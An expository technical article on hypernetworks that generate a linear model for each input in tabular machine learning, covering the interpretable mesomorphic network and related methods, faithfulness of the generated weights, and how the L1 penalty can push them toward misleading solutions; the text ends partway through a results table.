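# Neural networks that generate an interpretable model for each input

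## Linear models, explanations and networks that output weights

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the parameters of another model. That model is usually a second neural network, but it can also be one a person can read, such as a linear formula with a handful of coefficients. In that case, the hypernetwork takes in one input, such as a patient's record, and outputs coefficients for that input alone. The linear formula with those coefficients, called a per-instance linear model, then makes the prediction. Researchers who build these systems want the accuracy of a deep network and an account of which features raised or lowered each prediction. Much of the work concerns tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a named feature.

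### Linear models

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient, or weight, and adds up the results:

ŷ = w_0 + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_p x_p

The intercept w_0 is the prediction when every feature is zero. For a yes-or-no question, the same sum gives the logit, the logarithm of the odds of "yes", which a fixed curve converts into a probability. This is called logistic regression. People can read such a model because its inputs are quantities they already know, such as age or floor area. Each coefficient has a sign and a size, and because the terms are added together, a reader can see one feature's contribution without looking at the rest. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the observation that a simple model is its own best explanation. This holds only while the model is short. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016)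 point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that nobody can follow a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even when every weight is visible. Researchers are therefore interested in sparsity, which means that only a few weights are nonzero for a given input.

A linear model is limited because it applies the same coefficients to every case. If age matters only for smokers, a single weight on age will be wrong for both smokers and non-smokers unless the analyst suspects the interaction and adds a term for it. In a standard toy problem, two classes of points form interlocking half-moons that a small neural network separates easily but no straight line can.

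On real tables, the gap between linear models and more flexible ones varies with the dataset but is often present. *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data* (Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka, 2023) tested a deep hypernetwork that outputs linear models on 35 classification datasets, and it ranked above logistic regression by a statistically significant margin. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 carefully chosen datasets. With tuning and ensembling, the best deep learning methods equalled or beat gradient-boosted decision trees, long the standard choice for tables. Linear and logistic regression served only as a simple baseline in that comparison.

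### Explanations computed afterwards

The common way around this trade-off is to train whatever model predicts best and explain it later. Such a post-hoc explanation treats the finished model as a black box. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many altered copies of one input, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs the black box on every copy and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original and limiting the number of nonzero coefficients. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

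Lundberg and Lee's SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory to explain a prediction. It starts from the average prediction, reveals the features one at a time, and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. Because the changes depend on the order, SHAP averages them over all possible orders. These averages, added to the starting value, equal the model's output exactly, a property called local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee showed that only one set of attributions satisfies local accuracy, missingness (an absent feature gets no credit) and consistency (a feature's credit does not fall when its influence grows). *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates this uniqueness result. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is w_j (x_j − E[x_j]), the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average.

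Both methods need a separate computation for each prediction. In 2016, LIME took up to three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input, and around ten minutes to explain one prediction of an image network. Computers are faster now, but LIME still needs thousands of extra runs of the model. Exact SHAP values take even more computation, because the number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature, so in practice people estimate them. On a census dataset, Kadra and colleagues found that SHAP took 565 seconds on an ordinary deep network, compared with 0.02 seconds for their hypernetwork, which produces its weights in the same pass as the prediction.

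The other, more basic drawback is that the explanation did not produce the prediction. LIME's linear model is an approximation, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a faithful linear explanation may not exist where the black box curves sharply even close to the input. SHAP has the same problem even though its values sum exactly to the output, because the model did not compute the output by adding them.

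### Coefficients that vary

Statisticians had a different answer well before deep learning. In 1993 Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani set out the varying-coefficient model, which keeps the linear form but lets the coefficients change with some other variable z:

y = sum over j of x_j b_j(z)

For any fixed z, this is an ordinary linear model. Fan and Zhang (1999) credit the idea to Cleveland, Grosse and Shyu (1991) and note that traces of it had already appeared in textbooks. The variable z is called the effect modifier. In *Application of the varying coefficient model*, a study of smoking in Italy, the effect modifier is time, so a characteristic of the respondents can affect smoking differently in different years. The functions b_j may be piecewise polynomials or other smooth curves, which suit one or a few modifiers.

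Later work allowed more modifiers. In *A Pliable Lasso*, Tibshirani and Friedman (2017) let each coefficient vary with a set of modifiers, such as gender, age and time, but only as a sparse linear function. In *The Contextual Lasso*, Thompson, Dezfouli and Kohn (2023) compute the coefficients with a neural network, which can learn coefficient functions of almost any shape. They divide the inputs into context features, which determine the weights, and explanatory features, to which the model applies the weights.

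Their example is the price per square metre of homes in Beijing, with longitude and latitude as context. The coefficient on having an elevator is zero throughout the inner city, where buildings tend to be old and typically have no elevator. A higher floor lowers the price there, presumably because of the stairs, but hardly matters farther out. Renovation adds value everywhere, and most in the old centre. An ordinary regression would have to average these patterns into one coefficient per attribute. On this dataset, the model with varying coefficients predicted better than both a fixed sparse linear model and a deep network.

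The same features can serve as both z and x. The formula then becomes a sum of terms w_j(x) x_j, which is the per-instance linear model in its most general form.

### Hypernetworks

The neural precursor of these methods comes from a separate line of work. Ha, Dai and Le (2016), in *HyperNetworks*, named the hypernetwork and trained a small network to generate the weights of a larger one, to save parameters rather than to make the model readable. In one test on handwritten digits, a hypernetwork with 4,240 parameters expanded a list of four numbers into the 12,544 weights of an image-processing layer. The resulting classifier reached 99.24% accuracy, against 99.28% for the usual method. Those weights were static, meaning they stayed the same for every image once training ended. Ha and colleagues also built a dynamic version for text and other sequences, in which the weights change at every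 step depending on what the network has read so far. They trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's "fast weights" of 1992, where one network produces context-dependent weight changes for another.

In the notation of *Hypernetworks for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2026), a hypernetwork g with parameters φ takes a conditioning input z and outputs weights θ = g_φ(z). The primary model f uses those weights to predict ŷ = f_θ(x). Training adjusts only φ, by backpropagating the prediction error through f into g so that g learns to output weights that predict better. The training examples don't include correct weights. The error depends only on the prediction, so under this basic training any weights that give the right prediction are equally good.

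*A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) lists task descriptions, the structure of the target network, class identities and random noise as possible conditioning inputs. For tabular data, the most important choice is whether to condition on a single row or a whole dataset. Müller, Curino and Ramakrishnan (2023), in *MotherNet*, feed an entire labelled training set to a hypernetwork of 89 million parameters, which in one pass outputs 25,738 numbers that complete a small neural classifier. Bonet, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2024), in *HyperFast*, also generate a classifier from a labelled sample of a new dataset. Both systems use the same generated weights to classify every row, which saves time because a user with new data can skip training. The resulting classifier is an ordinary neural network, no easier to interpret than any other. Generating a linear model once per dataset would not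 help much, because its coefficients would be the same for every row, as in ordinary regression.

The weights of a per-instance linear model depend on the current input, as in the dynamic hypernetworks of Ha and colleagues. A large network generates the small model, as in MotherNet, but here the small model has one coefficient per feature and an intercept.

### Other networks with built-in explanations

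*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reviews networks that output an explanation with each prediction, and sorts them by the form of the explanation. Attribution-based networks assign each feature a share of the output. Others compute with explicit mathematical functions, base the prediction on human concepts, compare the input with representative cases, or apply logical rules. The survey places per-instance linear models in the attribution group, under "generalized coefficient attribution". This category also includes attention weights, which are nonnegative and sum to one, and self-explaining neural networks, where a penalty ties the coefficients to the model's gradient.

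The closest alternative is probably the neural additive model, which gives every feature its own small network and adds up their outputs. A given age therefore always contributes the same amount, whoever the person is. One curve per feature describes the whole model, which makes it easier to check. However, interactions need extra terms for pairs or larger groups of features, and the number of possible terms grows exponentially with the size of the groups allowed. A per-instance linear model needs no extra terms because the weight on age can depend on all the other features, but this also means that no single curve describes the effect of age.

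Ji and colleagues also warn that giving a network a separate part for computing contributions does not guarantee that the contributions are meaningful. Without further constraints, the values may reflect spurious correlations or interactions among features, and may vary from case to case. Judging whether this has happened requires definitions.

### Contribution, local effect and faithfulness

*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that distinguishes the terms. Suppose the right answer is always x_1 + 3x_2, so the answer for the input x_1 = 2, x_2 = 4 is 14. One hypernetwork outputs the weights w_1 = 1 and w_2 = 3 for every input. Another outputs w_1 = (x_1 + 3x_2)/x_1, which is 7 at this input, and w_2 = 0. Both set the intercept to zero, and both predict perfectly wherever x_1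 is not zero.

The contribution of a feature is its weight times its value, w_j(x) x_j. At x_1 = 2 and x_2 = 4, the weights 1 and 3 give contributions of 2 and 12, and the weights 7 and 0 give 14 and 0. The local effect of a feature is the partial derivative of the whole model's output, hypernetwork included, with respect to that feature. Both models compute the same function, so the local effects are 1 for x_1 and 3 for x_2 in each. In the model with weights 7 and 0, raising x_2 from 4 to 5 leaves w_2 at zero but increases w_1 from 7 to 8.5, so the output rises from 14 to 17. This model is also sparser, with one nonzero weight instead of two.

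Faithfulness means how well an explanation matches what the model does, and researchers test it in at least three ways that can disagree:

- **Exact sum.** The contributions and the intercept should add up to the output, or to the logit in classification. Both sets of weights pass, as every per-instance linear model must, so this test cannot tell them apart.
- **Local effect.** Each weight should equal the feature's local effect. The weights 1 and 3 pass; 7 and 0 fail badly. Since derivatives of a deep network can be noisy, Hammer and colleagues measure infidelity instead. They hold the weights for x fixed, use them to predict the model's output at several nearby points, and average the squared errors. At the single nearby point (2, 5) the model outputs 17. The weights 1 and 3 also give 17, an error of zero, while 7 and 0 give 14, a squared error of 9.
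- **Removal.** Setting a feature to zero, or to some other neutral value, should change the output by the amount of its contribution. Here it matters whether the hypernetwork gets to run again. With the weights held fixed, the change equals w_j(x) x_j by simple algebra, which is how Kadra and colleagues justify reading contributions as importance. If the network recomputes its weights after x_2 drops to zero, the output falls from 14 to 2. The contribution of 12 matches that fall, and the contribution of 0 does not.

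The effect of removing a feature also depends on which value counts as neutral. No living patient has a blood pressure of zero, so setting that feature to zero makes sense only after rescaling. Kadra and colleagues scale all features to the same mean and variance. If that mean is zero and the features are independent, the contribution w_j x_j equals the feature's SHAP value for the generated linear model with its weights held fixed.

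## How a network outputs a linear model for each input

Kadra and colleagues presented their hypernetwork at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 and called it the interpretable mesomorphic network (IMN). In chemistry, "mesomorphic" refers to an intermediate phase of matter, such as a liquid crystal. They chose this name because their network is deep as a whole but linear for any single input.

### From a row to a prediction

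IMN takes in one row of numbers. Kadra and colleagues first standardise the numerical features, so a value of 1.5 means 1.5 standard deviations above the average. They turn categories such as occupation into numbers and fill in missing numerical values with zero.

The row then passes through the backbone, the deep part of the network. IMN uses a TabResNet, a network for tables made of residual blocks, each of which adds its output to its input. By default it has two blocks, with 128 units per layer. An ordinary TabResNet classifier ends with one output per class, whereas for each class IMN's last layer outputs a weight for every feature and an intercept. With C classes and M features, that makes C × (M + 1) numbers per row. On the robert dataset, which has 10 classes and about 7,200 features, the network outputs about 72,000 coefficients for each row.

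The linear models then use the same row that went into the backbone. The logit of class c is

z_c(x) = w_c,0(x) + w_c,1(x) x_1 + … + w_c,M(x) x_M

and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

P(c | x) = exp(z_c(x)) / (sum over all classes k of exp(z_k(x)))

For regression, IMN outputs a single set of weights and an intercept, and the linear sum is the prediction.

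In this invented example, a loan dataset has three standardised features and two classes, "repays" and "defaults". One applicant has an above-average income (1.5), slightly above-average debt (0.5) and a below-average age (−1.0). The hypernetwork outputs the weights below for this applicant.

| | Income | Debt | Age | Intercept | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's value | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | | |
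| Weight for "repays" | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Contribution to "repays" | 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weight for "defaults" | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | |
| Contribution to "defaults" | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The exponentials of the two logits are about 2.46 and 0.90, so the probability of "repays" is 2.46 / (2.46 + 0.90), or 73%. Income contributed most to that figure. Age has a positive weight for "repays" but a negative contribution, because this applicant is younger than average.

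With two classes, the probability depends only on the gap between the logits, which is 1.0 here. Income accounts for 1.8 of the gap, debt for −0.5, age for −0.2 and the intercepts for −0.1. If the network added the same number to both income weights, both logits would change but the probability would stay the same, so comparing the two rows of weights is safer than reading one alone.

### Training

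Kadra and colleagues train the backbone and the weight-producing layer together. For each training row, the loss is

−log P(true class | x) + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the generated coefficients)

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which is small when the model gives the true class a high probability. The second is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. If the applicant in the example repaid, the first term is 0.31. The absolute values of the coefficients, including the intercepts as in the published formula, add up to 2.7. With the default λ of 0.1, the penalty is 0.27 and the total loss is 0.58.

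Changing the network's parameters to improve one applicant's coefficients alters the coefficients for every other row too, whereas LIME fits each case separately.

### Importance across a whole dataset

The contributions in the table describe one applicant. To rank features for a whole dataset, Kadra and colleagues average the absolute value of each feature's contribution over all rows. Suppose a second applicant has contributions to "repays" of −0.1 for income, −0.9 for debt and 0.2 for age. Over the two applicants, the global importance is 0.65 for income, 0.55 for debt and 0.2 for age. Without the absolute values, age's two contributions would cancel and age would seem irrelevant.

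On a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, IMN ranked capital gains first, followed by years of education and age. CatBoost, a popular program for gradient-boosted trees, also ranked capital gains first, but SHAP ranked them ninth when applied to a TabResNet. Nobody knows the true ranking, so Kadra and colleagues removed each method's top features one at a time and measured how much performance fell. The drops matched IMN's ranking more closely than they matched the other methods' rankings. In a second test, which involved telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, IMN correctly ranked odour first, since odour alone allows more than 98.5% accuracy. These tests suggest that the averages identify useful features, but they provide little evidence about whether the weights for a particular row are right.

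### Accuracy

The 35 datasets in the accuracy study come from the AutoML benchmark and have 690 to 539,383 rows and 5 to 7,201 features. Kadra and colleagues tuned every method on every dataset for 100 trials or one day, whichever came first. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They ranked the methods on each dataset, averaged the ranks and tested the differences at the 5% level.

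IMN ranked significantly above logistic regression, decision trees, random forests, neural additive models and TabNet, a network that uses attention to select features for each row. The comparison with neural additive models covers only the 18 datasets with two classes, because the available software could not handle more than two. The study found no significant difference between IMN, CatBoost and an ordinary TabResNet.

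The three may still differ in accuracy. TabResNet is the most informative comparison because it has the same backbone and differs mainly in what it outputs. Kadra and colleagues also list each dataset's results with default settings, in a table of 36 datasets rather than 35. TabResNet scored higher on 20 of these, IMN on 8, and the two tied on 8. Most of the gaps were 0.01 or less. The largest in TabResNet's favour was 0.030, on a dataset with 4,297 features, and the largest in IMN's favour was 0.038. Outputting a linear model therefore seems to reduce accuracy a little on most datasets, and slightly more on some of those with many features.

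In the same table, CatBoost scored higher than IMN on 24 datasets and lower on 7, with 4 ties. A sign test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.003. The study's own test compares many methods at once, so it requires a larger gap to reach significance. After tuning, the results still varied by dataset. On German credit data, IMN reached 0.863 and CatBoost 0.826, while on a dataset of employee access requests at Amazon, CatBoost reached 0.909 and IMN roughly 0.86. Tuned IMN has no score on two wide datasets, robert and the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, because the runs failed.

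### Speed

The median times over the benchmark were as follows.

| Method | Training (seconds) | Inference (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| IMN | 192 | 0.025 |
| TabResNet | 252 | 0.020 |
| TabNet | 237 | 1.60 |
| CatBoost | 63.2 | 0.20 |
| Random forest | 42.6 | 2.20 |
| Logistic regression | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Decision tree | 0.4 | 0.06 |

The first four methods ran on a graphics card and the other three on an ordinary processor, so part of the difference between the two groups comes from the hardware. IMN trained faster than TabResNet, but this may not hold elsewhere because the number of passes over the data was tuned. The two took nearly the same time at inference, and IMN's time includes producing the explanation. The gap between SHAP and IMN was largest when SHAP explained CatBoost on a dataset with 1,637 features, where SHAP took 4,318 seconds and IMN took 0.02 seconds.

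### Using one row's weights on its neighbours

The weights for one row define a straight boundary, or hyperplane, which could also classify other rows. If it classifies similar rows correctly, a reader can treat the weights as a rule for that region of the data, not just that row. Kadra and colleagues claim that IMN learns similar hyperplanes for neighbouring rows, and tested this on the two interlocking half-moons.

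The complete model, which generates new weights for each point, classified every point correctly. The neighbour test kept one point's weights fixed and used them to classify its nearest neighbours from each class, then repeated this for every point. Accuracy was 0.84 with 10 neighbours, 0.82 with 25, 0.78 with 50 and 0.77 with 100 or 200.

Some decline is inevitable because a straight line can't follow the curve of the moons. Taking neighbours from every class also makes the test harder, because the nearest points of the other class may be some distance away. Even so, with ten neighbours the fixed line misclassified about one in six points that the complete model gets right. The test also lacks an obvious baseline, which is how well a single line for the whole dataset would classify the same neighbours. One straight line can put most half-moon points on the correct side, so 0.77 is not very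 impressive.

The loss does not reward weights that also work for neighbouring inputs. Any agreement between neighbours' weights comes from the network's tendency to give similar outputs for similar inputs. Because the loss doesn't constrain the weights in this way, the network can also predict correctly with misleading weights.

### Why the generated model is linear

Kadra and colleagues say a possible limitation of their method is that the generated models, though readable, are linear. They suggest that a hypernetwork could instead output the split points and leaf values of a small decision tree, or a support vector machine that compares the row with informative neighbours.

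Using a linear model for each input limits the explanation more than the prediction. Suppose debt matters only for applicants with low incomes. IMN can give debt a large weight for a poor applicant and zero weight for a rich one, and both predictions will be right. But neither set of weights shows that the effect of debt depends on income. A small decision tree could show this by splitting first on income and then on debt.

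### One weight for every moment of a heartbeat

A weight on a named table column is easy to interpret, but images and signals have thousands of inputs that mean little individually. As a side experiment, Kadra and colleagues had ResNet50, a standard image network, generate a weight for every colour value of every pixel. This version reached 87.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 88.8% for the ordinary ResNet50. The difference was not significant over five training runs.

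*ECG-IMN* (Thambawita, Isaksen and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity through 12 channels called leads. A ten-second recording with 500 measurements per second on each lead has 60,000 values, and each needs a weight. A convolutional network scans short stretches of the recording and compresses the time axis to a quarter of its length. A second network, the transition decoder, expands the result to full length and outputs one weight for each lead and moment. A separate branch produces the intercept. As in IMN, the logit is the sum of each measured value times its weight, plus the intercept.

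Without the decoder, the model scored an AUROC of about 0.51 in separating heart attacks from normal recordings, which is close to guessing. With the decoder, it scored 0.963, and a black-box convolutional network scored 0.979. For disturbances of the heart's electrical conduction, at 100 measurements per second, the scores were 0.970 with the decoder and 0.973 for the black-box network. The recordings came from PTB-XL, a public database of 21,837 electrocardiograms. Thambawita and colleagues kept only recordings with either the disease label or the "normal" label, but not both. A hospital would also see the ambiguous cases, so accuracy there could be lower.

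60,000 contributions are too many to read individually, so Thambawita and colleagues add them up within sliding windows, for example of half a second, and colour the recording by the totals. Rapid swings between positive and negative contributions cancel out, which makes sustained changes in the waveform easier to see. However, a window with a total near zero may contain either nothing important or large contributions of opposite sign. They support the maps with visual comparisons and an interactive tool that lets a user delete a lead or a segment and see the probability change, but they don't score the maps against cardiologists' markings.

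### Weights that double as counterfactuals

A bank customer whose application fails may want to know what to change, which a list of contributions doesn't directly show. A counterfactual example does so by giving a similar input that would have led to a different decision. Marszałek, Książek and colleagues (2025), in *HyConEx*, train a hypernetwork that supplies counterfactuals along with its predictions. It outputs the same kind of weight matrix as IMN, with one row of weights W_m for each class m. To get a counterfactual for class m, it subtracts that row, without the intercept, from the input:

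x′ = x − W_m(x)

HyConEx uses the same numbers both as weights to score class m and as changes that should lead to class m. Ordinary training does not optimise for the second use, so Marszałek and colleagues add three terms to the loss. The first is small when the model assigns x′ to class m, using the new weights it generates at x′. The second keeps x′ close to x. The third penalises counterfactuals with unusual combinations of values. To identify these, they train a normalizing flow, a network that estimates how common a combination of values is within each class.

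Marszałek and colleagues tried different combinations of the terms on a credit dataset called Heloc. With only the prediction loss, none of the inputs x − W_m changed class. After they added the first term, all of them did, but the total absolute change averaged 6.39 and none was plausible. With all three terms, 99.7% changed class, the total absolute change averaged 0.42, and about 60% of the counterfactuals were more typical than the median training row.

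Because of the minus sign in the formula, moving to the counterfactual would lower the logit of class m by the sum of the squared weights in row W_m if the weights stayed fixed. The counterfactual can reach class m only if the other logits fall even further or the new weights at x′ favour it. A reader who checks the counterfactual using only the linear model for x could therefore get the wrong answer. HyConEx provides useful counterfactuals for the complete model, but its weights are harder to interpret as ordinary coefficients.

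The additional training also seems to reduce accuracy somewhat. In the 2025 experiments, HyConEx had a lower AUROC than IMN on 13 of 18 datasets and a higher one on 4. On the census data it scored 0.872 and IMN 0.915. But HyConEx produces counterfactuals much faster than PPCEF, a method that also uses a normalizing flow but searches for each counterfactual separately. On the half-moons, HyConEx took 0.003 seconds and PPCEF took 36 seconds, though PPCEF found smaller changes, with an average total of 0.34 against 0.50.

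### Generating explanations for an existing model

IMN, ECG-IMN and HyConEx all make their own predictions, which is no help to someone who already has a working black box. ILLUME, the system that Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Go Linear*, describe, uses a hypernetwork for post-hoc explanation instead. For each input, the hypernetwork outputs a matrix W(x) that combines the original features into a few new ones:

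z_r = sum over j of W_jr(x) x_j

A single logistic regression, with the same coefficients β_r for every input, then predicts the black box's decision from these new features. Because both steps are linear once W(x) is fixed, ILLUME can multiply them out to get a weight for each original feature:

ψ_j(x) = sum over r of β_r W_jr(x)

Suppose the logistic regression has coefficients of 2 and 1 on two new features, and age has a weight of 0.5 in the first feature and −0.2 in the second. The overall weight on age is then 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.8. Another person gets a different matrix, and so a different weight on age, but the logistic regression stays the same.

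Piaggesi and colleagues train the hypernetwork first. Its loss is lower when rows with similar values and similar black-box outputs are close together in the new features and have similar matrices. A further penalty keeps each matrix stable under small changes to the input. They then fit the logistic regression, which can be replaced with a decision tree so that ILLUME explains decisions with rules such as "age below 20 and income below 30,000". These rules partly provide the non-linear explanations that Kadra and colleagues suggested.

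ILLUME's weights add up to the output of the logistic regression, which may differ from the black box's output. Where the two disagree about a row, ILLUME substitutes the explanation of the nearest row on which they agree and for which the black box makes the same decision, so every row gets an explanation.

Piaggesi and colleagues measured correctness using artificial classifiers with known attributions. They computed the cosine similarity between the true and estimated attributions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. With four features, ILLUME scored 0.59, LIME 0.42 and SHAP 0.30. With 16 relevant features and 48 irrelevant ones, the scores fell to 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03. ILLUME did best in both cases, but none of the explanations was much use in the second.

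On 18 real datasets, LIME scored slightly higher than ILLUME, at 0.978 against 0.959, on a test of whether similar rows get similar explanations. SHAP scored highest on a test of whether explanations differ more when the black box's outputs differ more. The difference between ILLUME and the best method was not statistically significant on either test. ILLUME was also much faster. With 16 features, it took about 4.5 milliseconds per explanation after 8.5 seconds of training, whereas LIME took 8.3 seconds per explanation with only 8 features.

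### Fitting the weights instead of generating them

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) describes TICL³, a method that produces a linear model for each input without a hypernetwork. It uses TabICLv2, a pretrained network that predicts new rows from a set of labelled examples without further training. TICL³ first fits one linear model to TabICLv2's predictions for the whole training set. For each new row, it finds the training rows whose TabICLv2 representations are most similar to the new row's and fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on them. It then adds the two sets of coefficients and uses the resulting linear model to make the prediction.

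Over 386 classification evaluations, TICL³ was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2, and it beat CatBoost in 266 of them. It also addresses the weakness seen in IMN's neighbour test. IMN trains the weights for each row to predict only that row, while TICL³ fits its coefficients to a group of similar rows. TICL³ needs more computation per prediction because it has to search for neighbours and fit a new model each time.

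Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions don't show how the features affected the choice of neighbours or the fitted coefficients. IMN has the same limitation, because its contributions show how the weights produced the prediction but not how the network computed those weights from the row's features.

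## Why the generated weights can misdescribe the prediction

For every input, some weights give the same prediction but misdescribe how the output responds to the features. At the input (2, 4), for example, the weights 7 and 0 gave the same prediction as the weights 1 and 3, but only 1 and 3 describe that response correctly.

### Many weights for one prediction

The error depends on the generated weights only through

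w_0(x) + w_1(x) x_1 + … + w_p(x) x_p

For one input, this is a single equation for p + 1 numbers, so any feature weights can satisfy it if the intercept is set to match. At (2, 4), where the correct output is 14, changing the weight on x_2 from 3 to −3 lowers the sum by 24, and an intercept of 24 restores it. A reader would conclude from the new weight that x_2 reduces the output, although the output rises with x_2.

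Ordinary regression avoids this problem because it uses the same coefficients for every row. If the inputs (2, 4), (1, 1) and (0, 1) have outputs 14, 4 and 3, only an intercept of 0 and weights of 1 and 3 fit all three. A hypernetwork can use a different intercept and weights for each row, so the three rows give three equations for nine unknowns. More data helps it learn the right output for more inputs, but every new row adds another set of undetermined weights.

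In the extreme case, all the feature weights are zero and the intercept equals the prediction. The model is then an ordinary deep network with a linear formula attached. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) likewise write in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* that, without further constraints, a linear model whose coefficients depend on the input is no more interpretable than any other deep network. They want the model to behave like a linear model near each input as well as have the form of one.

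Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions, which rules out some of the alternatives in practice. In the model that gives the weights 7 and 0, the weight on x_1 is 1 + 3x_2/x_1. When x_2 is 4, this weight grows from 7 at x_1 = 2 to 1,201 at x_1 = 0.01, and a network would struggle to learn such a steep function. But smoothness does not rule out the extreme case, because an intercept that equals the prediction is exactly as smooth as the prediction.

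### The gap between weights and local effects

The local effect of a feature includes any change in the weights that the feature causes. Differentiating the sum with the product rule gives

∂f/∂x_j = w_j(x) + ∂w_0/∂x_j + sum over k of x_k ∂w_k/∂x_j

The weight w_j(x) is only the first term. The other terms measure how much the output changes because the network generates a new intercept and new weights when x_j changes. In the model with weights 7 and 0, increasing x_1 reduces w_1 at a rate of 3x_2/x_1², which is 3 at (2, 4). Multiplied by x_1 = 2, this subtracts 6 from the weight of 7 and leaves the true local effect of 1. For x_2, whose weight is zero, the extra terms make up the whole local effect.

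A weight equals the local effect when the extra terms add up to zero. This happens if the intercept and all the weights stay constant around x. It also happens for an explanatory feature that has no influence on the weights, as when the network computes them from separate context features. The extra terms can also cancel. For the function 1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2, the local effects are 1 + x_2 and 1 + x_1. A hypernetwork can output these as weights if it also outputs an intercept of 1 − x_1x_2. A set of weights like this exists for every differentiable function, but minimizing the prediction error does not favor it over other weights that give the same predictions.

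Preventing a feature from influencing its own weight isn't enough. Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, describe a network that multiplies each coefficient of a linear model by a correction computed from all the other features. Their formula for the local effect still contains the terms in which x_j changes the weights of other features. These terms disappear when every feature is at its mean, which is zero after standardisation, because each is multiplied by a feature value. Elsewhere they can be very large. Xu and colleagues test their method on data from the function

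y = 3x_1(1 + tanh(10x_2)) − 3x_2(1 + sin(−2x_1))

plus a little noise. At x_1 = 1 and x_2 = 0, the weight on x_2 in this formula is −0.27, but its local effect is 29.7, because x_2 also controls the weight on x_1. Raising x_2 from 0 to 0.1 increases the output by about 2.26, whereas the weight alone would suggest a fall of 0.03. These are the correct weights for the function that generated the data, so a network that learned the function perfectly in this form would have the same discrepancy.

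### What the L1 penalty favours

Hammer and colleagues argue that the L1 penalty in IMN makes the weights more misleading by pushing the network to put the whole prediction on a single, badly wrong weight. Their example is the weights 7 and 0. The argument is partly right, but the penalty doesn't favour those particular weights.

The penalty is proportional to |w_0| + |w_1| + … + |w_p|, where w_0 is the intercept. Increasing w_j by 1 changes the output by x_j, while increasing the intercept by 1 changes it by 1. The way to reach a given output with the smallest penalty is therefore to find the largest of 1, |x_1|, …, |x_p| and set every weight to zero except the corresponding one. At (2, 4), the largest is x_2 = 4, so the solution with the smallest penalty for an output of 14 has a weight of 14/4 = 3.5 on x_2 and zero elsewhere.

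| Solution at (2, 4) | Intercept | Weight on x_1 | Weight on x_2 | Output | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | 0 | 1 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| All on x_1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| All on x_2 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 14 | 3.5 |
| All in the intercept | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |

The penalty is higher for the weights 7 and 0 than for the true weights, so it discourages that error. It does favour the false weights 0 and 3.5 over the true ones, but these are a milder error, and at the default λ of 0.1 they reduce the loss by only 0.05.

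Other inputs give worse results. At (4, 2), the output is 10 and the solution with the lowest penalty puts a weight of 2.5 on x_1 and nothing on x_2, although x_2 has three times the effect of x_1. A third feature with no influence on the output could receive all the weight. If its value is 5 at the input (2, 4, 5), a weight of 14/5 = 2.8 on it has a lower penalty than any solution that uses x_1 or x_2. With standardised features, the lowest-penalty solution puts all the weight on whichever feature is furthest from its average, whether or not that feature affects the output.

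If every feature in a row is smaller than 1 in absolute value, the penalty is smallest when the whole output is in the intercept. For independent, normally distributed features that have been standardised, this is true of about 47% of rows with two features but only about 2% with ten. Collapse into the intercept is therefore mainly a risk for tables with few columns. In wide tables, the penalty pushes weight onto whichever feature has the most extreme value.

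Exempting the intercept from the penalty would make the problem worse, because the network could then put each input's whole prediction in the intercept without penalty. Eisenberg and colleagues leave the intercept unpenalised in TICL³, but they fit each intercept to many rows at once, so it can't match every row's prediction separately. Removing the L1 penalty would make all four solutions in the table equally good, and which one the network learned would depend on how training went.

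This calculation treats each input separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all inputs. To follow the optimal solution exactly, the weights it generates would have to change abruptly wherever a different feature became the largest. Training may therefore end far from that solution.

### A collapse into the intercept

Hammer and colleagues observed such a collapse in an experiment with known effects. They generated data from

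y = 1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2

with standard normal features, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Even a perfect model would have a mean squared error of about 0.010. They trained IMN on 2,000 rows with a plain multilayer perceptron as the backbone, and it reached a test error of 0.0115. They then looked at the weights for one test row, where x_1 = −0.0951 and x_2 = −0.3330. The table also includes a second network with the TabResNet backbone.

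| | True value | IMN, multilayer perceptron | IMN, TabResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.9683 | 0.5930 | 0.8883 |
| Effect of x_1 | 0.6670 | −0.0046 | 0.4877 |
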